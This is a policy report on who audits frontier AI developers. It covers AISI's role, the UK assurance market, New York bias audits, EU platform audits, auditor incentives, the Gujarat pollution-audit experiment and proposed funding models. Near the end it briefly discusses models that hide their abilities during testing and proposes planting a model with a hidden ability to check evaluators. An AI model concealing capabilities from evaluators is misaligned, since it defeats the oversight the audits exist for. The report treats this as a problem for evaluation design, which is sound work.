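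Larkfield could probably count a test by AISI towards its commitment under the EU code, since AISI is financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. If AISI declined, Larkfield could cite the refusal as evidence of a failed search. But a test of the model would not satisfy the Illinois requirement for a compliance audit, and it would not replace an assessment by an IVO with a US federal licence if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

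AISI does not present its work as certification. In *Early lessons* it judged the science "too nascent" for evaluators to give confident assurances that a system is safe. It also did not want to reveal its full testing methods to developers. Withholding them makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test, but would also make it harder for a foreign regulator to check whether the test was good enough. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute to technical standards instead.

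Demand for AISI's help may soon grow. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham was offering companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation and opening its capabilities to other countries (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told MPs the same day that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). If AISI had to supply these experts, it would have far fewer people left for other tests.

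Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and suggest that AISI do more to help private firms. AISI already provides free software for building and running evaluations, called Inspect, so new evaluators don't have to write their own. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. AISI could do the most good by concentrating on tests that need secret information and leaving other work to private evaluators, but only if there are enough of them.

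### The government's plan for private assurance

The UK's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how the government hopes to improve the private market for AI assurance. "AI assurance" means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It ranges from a bias check on recruitment software to an audit of a company's management.

The government found four barriers. The first was that customers could not easily tell good services from bad ones. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The second was a shortage of people who knew machine learning as well as law, governance and standards. Firms trained auditors themselves because the available courses were expensive or of little practical use. The third was limited access to information, since clients feared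 exposing commercial secrets. The fourth was limited innovation, because assurance firms knew too little about how developers build their systems and investors had little incentive to pay for new methods.

To improve quality, the government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying the methods they use or accrediting the firms that employ them.

| Option | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
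|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | Customers can see that a firm's staff are qualified, and newcomers have a route into the work | It depends on courses and qualifications that are not yet in place |
| Certify processes, such as a method for bias audits | Different firms offer more consistent services | It is slow and costly for small firms, and may imply agreement on methods that are still changing |
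| Accredit firms | Competent firms gain credibility at home and abroad | Few suitable standards exist, and firms' services vary too much for one set of requirements |

The government chose to start with professionals because it judged the market too young to get the full benefit of the other two options. It suggested AI auditing as the first speciality because auditing is relatively mature. It also thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to add certification or registration later. Unlike registration in California, this registration requires an assessment against professional standards.

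In Illinois, a firm can qualify through experts who never join the audit. A certificate would prevent this because it belongs to the person doing the work. Specialists could also keep their certificates as they move between universities, small evaluators and audit firms, which would make it easier to assemble temporary teams.

But a personal certificate is not evidence about the employer. A certified biologist might work for a firm that Larkfield partly owns and that cannot store an unreleased model securely. An accreditation body could check the firm's ownership, its security and how it assembles teams with the right mix of skills. Professional certification is a reasonable start, but a law on frontier models would also need some check on the firm.

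UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. These bodies check a company's procedures for managing AI, not its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate models used in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. This would be closer to what frontier evaluation needs and would provide a standard where none exists now, but ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit.

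Progress has been slow. techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement by a technology trade association, reports that a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, was still working in September 2026 on the code of ethics, the skills framework and a guide to the information that assurance firms need. The government has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, to help make assurance methods comparable. The government's £11 million innovation fund, equal to about two months of AISI's regular budget, was due to open in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing priorities for its opening.

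### The count of UK assurance firms

In its 2024 survey, *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and estimated that 161 assurance firms were based in the country. The sector employed about 12,500 people, or roughly 24 per company, and contributed about £1 billion to the economy.

Very few of these companies evaluate frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty as examples of firms that have grown up around AISI. tomsmilton lists Apollo and Conjecture, an AI safety company, alongside various non-profit research groups. Apollo was the only London firm among the private testers that OpenAI named for GPT-5. Probably fewer than five British firms have a public record of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, which would be less than 1 per cent of the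 official count. Others may do such work confidentially, but there would have to be many of them to raise that share substantially.

The two figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. The market includes companies that sell software tools for checking AI, and the government says third-party assurance firms are a relatively small part of it. Most potential customers also use AI rather than train frontier models. techUK attributes the growth in demand to investors, insurers and procurement teams that want evidence about the AI products a company makes or buys. In an earlier government competition, the four winning teams developed ways to audit bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

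A firm that checks a bank's lending software for bias may know statistics and discrimination law well, but it will not usually employ anyone who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. It may also lack secure computers for an unreleased model, and developers have little reason to give it access to such a model. The government expects the assurance market to be worth £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if it can remove the barriers to AI adoption. The market could grow that much by serving banks, hospitals and employers, without adding any evaluators of biological weapons risk.

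The official count is a better guide to the supply of compliance auditors. Some of the 161 firms could probably review a developer's documents and access logs, and in time meet the Illinois competence test. Companies that already attack AI systems to find their weaknesses could move into testing frontier models for hacking sooner than ordinary audit firms. Private evaluators may be able to recruit most quickly from former AISI staff, who have already tested unreleased models under government security rules, but each departure shrinks AISI's own team.

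## Earlier audit duties for New York hiring tools and large EU platforms

Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so nobody yet knows how frontier developers will interpret terms such as "competent" and "independent". Two older laws that require companies to hire outside auditors for their algorithms offer some evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Neither law requires auditors to get official approval first, so neither created a queue like the one for EU medical-device certificates. But few New York employers have published an audit. Almost every large EU platform has published one, though the quality of those audits is disputed.

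### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since July 2023.

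The main result of the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

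The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the broader groups. In the department's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.979 compared with men, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 compared with white men. Only 17 Native American women applied, and the tool advanced seven. If it had advanced eight, their ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which would include Native American women in this example.

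For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both ratios are 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, the audit will not show that disparity. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the required measures because they do not reflect how employers use the tools.

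### Who may do the audit, and who decides that one is needed

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They disqualify anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These restrictions do not prevent an auditor from joining the vendor immediately after the audit.

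New York's definition of an independent auditor does not require expertise. The Illinois senator worried that his next-door neighbour could be an auditor, and in New York the neighbour could be, as long as he or she had no ties to the employer or the tool. The arithmetic is easy, but the rest of the job is harder. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

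Employers have even more freedom to decide whether they need an audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the department defined this narrowly. It means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A bank that gives a program's CV score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, needs an audit. A bank that uses the same program but swaps the weights of the score and the interview doesn't. A rejected candidate has no way of checking whether the bank judged this correctly.

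### What researchers found in New York

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined compliance with the law about five months after it took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent of the sample) and 13 of the required notices to candidates (about 3 per cent).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still have been looking for an auditor, or it may have had an audit done and withheld the results on legal advice or posted them where the students did not look. The researchers use the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones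 that don't.

Wright and colleagues also explain why an employer might choose not to publish an audit. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit with a bad ratio could help start a much more expensive discrimination case. This may also be why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, since employers with worse results had more reason not to publish.

A shortage of auditors probably does not explain much of why so few employers published audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, by 11 auditors. Three specialist firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, had produced more than half the reports. That seems a light workload for sixteen months, although the auditors may also have done audits that were never published. The simplest explanation is that most employers did not think they had to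 hire an auditor, or did not expect anyone to check.

The audits that employers did publish were often weak. Of these, 83 per cent lacked demographic information for at least some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the tool might also have assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would fall from 40 per cent to 27 per cent (40 out of 150), and the ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

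Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing. They found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

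Employers without enough real data may use test data, and 16 per cent of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores will usually produce similar results for every group, however the tool treats real people, so these audits complied with the law in name only. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its audits, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

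### The Comptroller's check on enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the department.

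Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The two reviews therefore compared how well officials checked those employers, and did not establish how many other employers should have had an audit.

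The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because candidates rarely know enough to complain and most test complaints did not reach the department. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the city's technology office, which it had seldom done before, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

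### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives companies much less room to decide that the audit duty does not apply to them. The European Commission designates each platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. Article 37 requires the company behind each one to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its obligations under the Act. These include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

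Article 37 sets separate requirements for independence and expertise. In the 12 months before the audit, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters audited, and it must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterward. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management, along with technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics. But the Act does not say how much expertise is enough, and no public body licenses the auditors.

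Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out most of the early DSA audits, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). They had the staff, the procedures and existing relationships with many of the companies.

Those relationships worried researchers. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the possibility that PwC or EY might hesitate to publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation algorithms if the same firm also audited the company's accounts. It also casts doubt on whether a specialist subcontractor's negative opinion would remain in the main auditor's report.

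### What the platform auditors found

The 2026 audit reports are still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, and that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The auditor found the problem, but platforms may reject an auditor's recommendations if they explain why.

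KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 2025 round, the latest with full counts. Of 23 reports, 19 contained a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive and Snapchat's was positive with comments, while the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission was still investigating both. On individual obligations, 79 per cent of opinions were positive, 15 per cent positive with comments and 6 per cent negative. The last two groups made up about a fifth of opinions, down from 28 per cent the year before. These percentages exclude cases where the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

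The number of negative overall opinions suggests that accounting firms will criticise large clients, despite researchers' fears that they wouldn't. But a platform can get a negative overall opinion for just a few failures. The opinions on individual duties show what kind of failure the auditors tended to find.

| Duty under the DSA | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
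| Tell people promptly what happened to the content they reported and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors' privacy, safety and security | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Explain what drives recommendations | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can check compliance with the duty to notify people by sampling notices and their dates, but has no comparable way to check whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on elections or on teenagers' mental health. Auditors mostly responded to this second kind of duty with comments, which KPMG attributes to the duties' broad and subjective wording. It seems more likely that auditors were reluctant to fail a client on a question with no agreed answer, though platforms may also have done better on systemic risk than on notices.

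X's auditors differed on these questions. In the first round, FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on several matters that the Commission was investigating, including systemic risk. DSA Observatory writes that EY, Deloitte and KPMG had been trying to establish a norm against this. X then replaced FTI, a consulting firm, with the accounting firm BDO. Where the auditor gave an opinion on an individual obligation in the 2025 report, it was positive, sometimes with comments. The overall opinion was negative only because of the number of open investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included a defective public archive of advertisements.

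X may have improved between the two audits, and the fine may concern an earlier period than BDO's report. Even so, X received a critical audit, changed its auditor and then received a much more favorable audit, which shows other companies how they might avoid further criticism.

### How deep the platform audits went

Researchers have criticised the audits for inconsistency. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms checked one narrow duty, to let users declare that a post contains advertising. All eight platforms passed, but the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently, and some checked it much more rigorously than others. If auditors cannot agree on what this duty means, they are unlikely to agree on systemic risk. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some auditors also measured compliance against benchmarks that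 the platforms had defined.

Sampling is another weakness. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how platforms and auditors select the cases they check, and what the variation between audit reports means for setting a common standard. Sample size matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a platform wrongly handles 1 per cent of reports about child abuse. An auditor who checks 100 reports at random has a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 reports, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Readers therefore need to know the sample size to judge how reliable a clean result is.

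Auditors can test a company's controls (its procedures for preventing errors) or test the outcomes directly. KPMG found that the reports did not consistently disclose which method the auditor had used. But for recommendation algorithms, no platform's controls were mature enough for the auditor to rely on them alone, so every auditor tested at least some outcomes. Testing outcomes is better than only reviewing documents, but the tests may not have been good enough to reveal how an algorithm behaves.

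Outsiders have trouble settling this question. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which drew on legal and computing expertise, examined whether the methods described in the first audit reports could plausibly assess the algorithms. It had access only to the public versions of the reports and could not verify that auditors had done what they described. It also suggested that confidentiality agreements might make interviews with auditors impossible.

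### What carries over to frontier models

New York's main problem is unlikely to recur in Illinois. Larkfield cannot escape an Illinois audit by giving its model less weight in a decision, because whether the law applies depends on computing power and revenue. The law will cover only a few companies, and each must publish a redacted report, so a missing report would be obvious. Similarly, under the DSA, anyone could see by December 2025 that two designated platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit report.

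The EU's Code of Practice is more like New York's law, because a developer that uses one of its two exceptions to outside evaluation explains this to the AI Office, not the public. If Larkfield's published summary doesn't name an evaluator, an outsider cannot tell whether Larkfield used an exception, hired an evaluator without saying so, or broke its commitment. This is the same null compliance problem as in New York, except that the AI Office can ask Larkfield for the answer. A short public notice each time a developer used an exception would solve most of the problem without revealing any secrets.

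Experience under both laws is somewhat reassuring about the supply of compliance auditors. Specialist firms appeared in New York to do fairly simple calculations, and accounting firms entered the EU market although it had only 19 platforms and search engines to audit in the first year. Such firms could probably also do the audits in Illinois, which mainly check whether a company follows its own rules. But neither law required auditors to find out whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon or would hide its abilities during a test, so the quick arrival of accountants and statisticians is weak evidence of how soon more people will be able to do that work.

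Illinois audits could repeat the problem seen in platform audits of systemic risk, where auditors mostly gave a pass with comments on vague questions. Auditors will readily report that a developer's safety committee met after a release instead of before it, because that is easy to check. Whether the company used its "strongest methods" to test for biological risk is a vaguer question. Illinois auditors may well report many procedural faults and very few negative findings about danger. More specific promises in developers' frameworks would help, as would a common rule on how many records an auditor must sample.

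New York's experience also shows that a regulator needs some expertise of its own. The city's department missed most of the possible violations that the Comptroller found at the same companies. The Illinois attorney general will have to review harder reports about more complicated systems. In the EU, the Commission supplements audits with its own inquiries. By January 2026 it had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations. Illinois could get part of the benefit of such checks cheaply by paying independent experts to recheck a few audits each year.

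The EU's platform auditors will soon audit a frontier developer. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) puts its EU users at 159 million. Platforms designated in 2024 had to complete their first audit reports in 2025, so OpenAI's is probably due in 2027, before the first Illinois audit. The audit will give an accounting or consulting firm practice in examining a company that trains frontier models, but the firm could meet Article 37's requirements without testing whether those models can plan a cyberattack.

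## Who selects and pays the auditor

X could replace the auditor that criticized it because the EU's Digital Services Act lets each platform choose and pay its own auditor. Illinois lets frontier developers do the same, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest ones would choose among licensed independent verification organizations. An auditor chosen this way can meet every formal test of independence, such as owning no shares in its client and charging a fixed fee, and still lose next year's contract for reporting bad news.

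### Why a paid auditor may soften its findings

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from Larkfield, hopes to keep the client for four more years, and finds a serious failure. If reporting the failure makes Larkfield 40 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, reporting it has an expected cost of $800,000 (0.4 × $2 million). If the firm softens the finding, there is perhaps a 5 per cent chance that somebody will find out, which would cost it $3 million in lost business, so the expected cost of softening is $150,000. Many auditors would report the failure anyway, but they would expect to lose money by doing so.

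The problem can arise even when every auditor is honest. If five auditors set slightly different standards for what counts as a serious failure, Larkfield can hire the most lenient one. Over time, strict auditors will lose work to lenient ones without any auditor ever changing a report.

In Desai's hypothetical example of this pressure, an evaluator finds a serious security flaw in a model, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. Under the White House accord, an independent committee of the developer's board would oversee findings and responses. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. These measures are sensible, but the developer would still choose and pay the assessor, as the clients of Desai's own firm do. An Indian state tried several similar safeguards in its pollution audits, with poor results.

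### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's most polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state certified the auditors, required them to have relevant degrees, limited them to three consecutive years at the same factory and could decertify them for false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories still paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

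The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. There were 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
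- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

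Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported 84 per cent of readings within the legal limits, but only 56 per cent of the repeat readings were. The gap was widest for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

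The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, and a suspicious number of particulate readings were still just under the limit.

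### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28 per cent.

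The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution but those slightly over the limit mostly did not. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, since accurate reports changed a plant's behaviour only where it expected someone to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was less than half the limit.

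In Illinois, a critical audit carries no penalty in itself. If a court-appointed auditor reported that Larkfield had not tested its model thoroughly enough for biological risk, Larkfield would have little reason to improve its tests unless it feared a lawsuit, bad publicity or an order from the state.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers introduced the changes together, and their sample was too small to test each one separately. They therefore cannot say how much random assignment, the central pool and the repeat readings each contributed to the improvement.

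There is some indirect evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the results.

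The changes are also likely to work better together. In the earlier example, softening a finding saved Larkfield's auditor $650,000. Repeat checks on a fifth of the auditor's work would raise the chance of exposure from 5 to about 24 per cent and the expected cost of softening to $720,000. That is still less than the $800,000 that honesty would cost the auditor if Larkfield could dismiss it. Assigning the auditor would remove that cost, but Larkfield could still offer it consulting work in return for softening a finding. With checks as well, Larkfield would have to offer much more to make softening worthwhile.

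Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them, and that factories pay a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* confirms that the regulator acted on the recommendation. J-PAL does not say whether the repeat checks and accuracy bonuses continued, and it gives no figures for false reports under the permanent scheme. If the state dropped the checks and bonuses, the permanent scheme could be less effective than the experiment.

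### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar separation for AI. An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them audits and collect fees from the industry. The government would directly oversee the auditing firms. The proposal, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, draws on existing federal systems for safety testing and auditing. They note that toy makers and drug companies cannot certify their own products as safe.

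A federal clearinghouse would take the choice of auditor away from the developer, but it would give the government more influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence is growing. They give this as one reason to rely on private auditors under federal oversight. But an administration that wanted to protect a favoured company or punish an unfriendly one could still try to influence accreditation or assignments. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's leaders and a published method for assigning auditors would make this harder.

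Developers would pay the industry fees voluntarily. If they could opt out without consequences, those with the most to hide probably would, and the clearinghouse would mainly audit the developers that least needed it. A law such as the Illinois act could solve this by accepting only audits the clearinghouse assigned.

The EU AI Act already prevents companies that build certain high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models from choosing their auditor. The Commission chooses the notified body instead, without a new fund or agency.

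### A common assessment fund

In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a fund that the industry could start without new legislation. They were inspired by Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association. The association grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices.

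Frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Five such companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. The upper figure is well above the regular budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, so the fund could support substantial testing. Philanthropists could also contribute.

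An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualified as an assessor, approve methods, and move assessors to another company after a set period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

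| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who decides which auditors qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless the attorney general objects |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool raised for the study | The state pollution regulator |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse, under federal oversight |
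| Common assessment fund | The non-profit that runs the fund | Developers and philanthropists | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later |

The fund would stop a single developer from punishing an assessor, but it might not protect assessors from developers acting together. If contributions are voluntary, three large companies could threaten to leave after a run of critical reports, which would give the fund a reason to choose more lenient assessors. Binding multi-year commitments would reduce this risk. A compulsory levy would reduce it further but would require a law.

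Evaluators would also come to depend on the fund. One that now has several clients could end up with a single payer, and losing the fund's approval could put it out of business. Evaluators already get much of their money from a small group of donors and companies, so this dependence would be only partly new. The fund would still need an appeals process and clear reasons for dropping an evaluator.

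### Whether repeat checks would work for AI

There is an agreed way to measure pollution. The limit for particulates in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. If an auditor reported 140 and the college measured 400 ten days later, the regulator had good reason to doubt the auditor.

Evaluations of frontier models seldom allow such a comparison. Suppose one team concludes that Larkfield's model cannot help make a biological weapon, and a second team gets a workable protocol from it. The first team may have been lenient, or the second may have tried a better approach. CDT adds that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise, so two honest teams could also disagree about what to test.

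An accuracy bonus could even do harm. If evaluators earned more when their results matched a second team's, the safest strategy would be to run the same well-known tests as everyone else. An evaluator that spent three weeks on an unusual attack and found something alarming might lose its bonus because the second team had not tried that attack.

Duflo and colleagues mention a possible way around this from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They regarded repeat readings as a good substitute in Gujarat, but the original idea may be more useful for AI. A government laboratory could train a model to hide a known ability, give it to an evaluator alongside ordinary work, and see whether the evaluator found the ability. This would test the evaluator's skill and effort against a known answer.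 It would not prove that the evaluator could find a different failure in Larkfield's real model, and building realistic test models would be expensive.

Compliance audits are closer to the pollution case, because a second auditor can check whether Larkfield's safety committee met before a release, or whether each copy of the weights had two approvals. The clearinghouse could therefore start with repeat checks on these audits, where a disagreement would usually mean one auditor had made a mistake.

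### Random assignment among three evaluators

The number of auditors matters as much as the measurement. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, many of them interchangeable, whereas AI evaluators specialise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) that "the AI universe is a very small one".

Suppose three organisations qualify to test for biological weapons. Larkfield owns part of one, and another has no free staff until the autumn. The clearinghouse then has only one organisation to draw from, so if that organisation has close ties to Larkfield's staff, random assignment will not avoid them.

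Even if all three biology evaluators are available, the clearinghouse will find it hard to discipline them. Gujarat's regulator could exclude one audit firm without disrupting the system, but excluding one of these evaluators would remove a third of the supply, and perhaps more if it was the largest. The evaluators would know this, so the threat of exclusion would not deter them much.

Assignment would still prevent Larkfield from choosing the most lenient of the three or dismissing one for a critical report. The Federation of American Scientists asks only that assignment be neutral, so the clearinghouse could match evaluators to models by expertise instead of using a lottery, as long as the developer had no say in the choice.

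Duflo and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. First, assignments should probably last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works. This applies to AI companies, where an evaluator may need weeks to understand the internal systems. But longer assignments also increase the risk of cultural capture. Second, markets with few auditors may need less reform, because each auditor has a visible reputation to protect. The economists add, however, that recent American experience shows reputation alone is not enough, even in very concentrated markets.

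### Whether pooled money would create more evaluators

Supporters of pooled funding can reply that the shortage results partly from how evaluators are paid. A small non-profit with a one-year grant cannot easily promise a biologist a permanent job or buy secure computers for unreleased models. A fund that guaranteed five years of work would let it do both. The Federation of American Scientists makes stable funding for new entrants one of its four main recommendations, so its clearinghouse is partly a plan to increase the supply of evaluators.

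Evidence from Gujarat modestly supports this. The central pool paid nearly twice the usual price, and in both years auditors offered to do more audits than there were plants. But the state had already certified these firms, so their response shows that better pay attracts existing auditors, not that it produces new ones. The total number of audit firms fell from the first year to the second. Training someone to test a frontier model for biological risk also takes much longer than buying equipment to measure smoke.

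The fund's effect on the supply of evaluators would depend on how it spent its money. If it paid only for completed assessments, most of the money would go to organisations that already had staff. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a track record in red teaming, which would protect quality but exclude a new group of capable scientists. The fund could instead pay some evaluators to keep spare staff available, and pay newcomers to work alongside experienced teams until they had their own track record.

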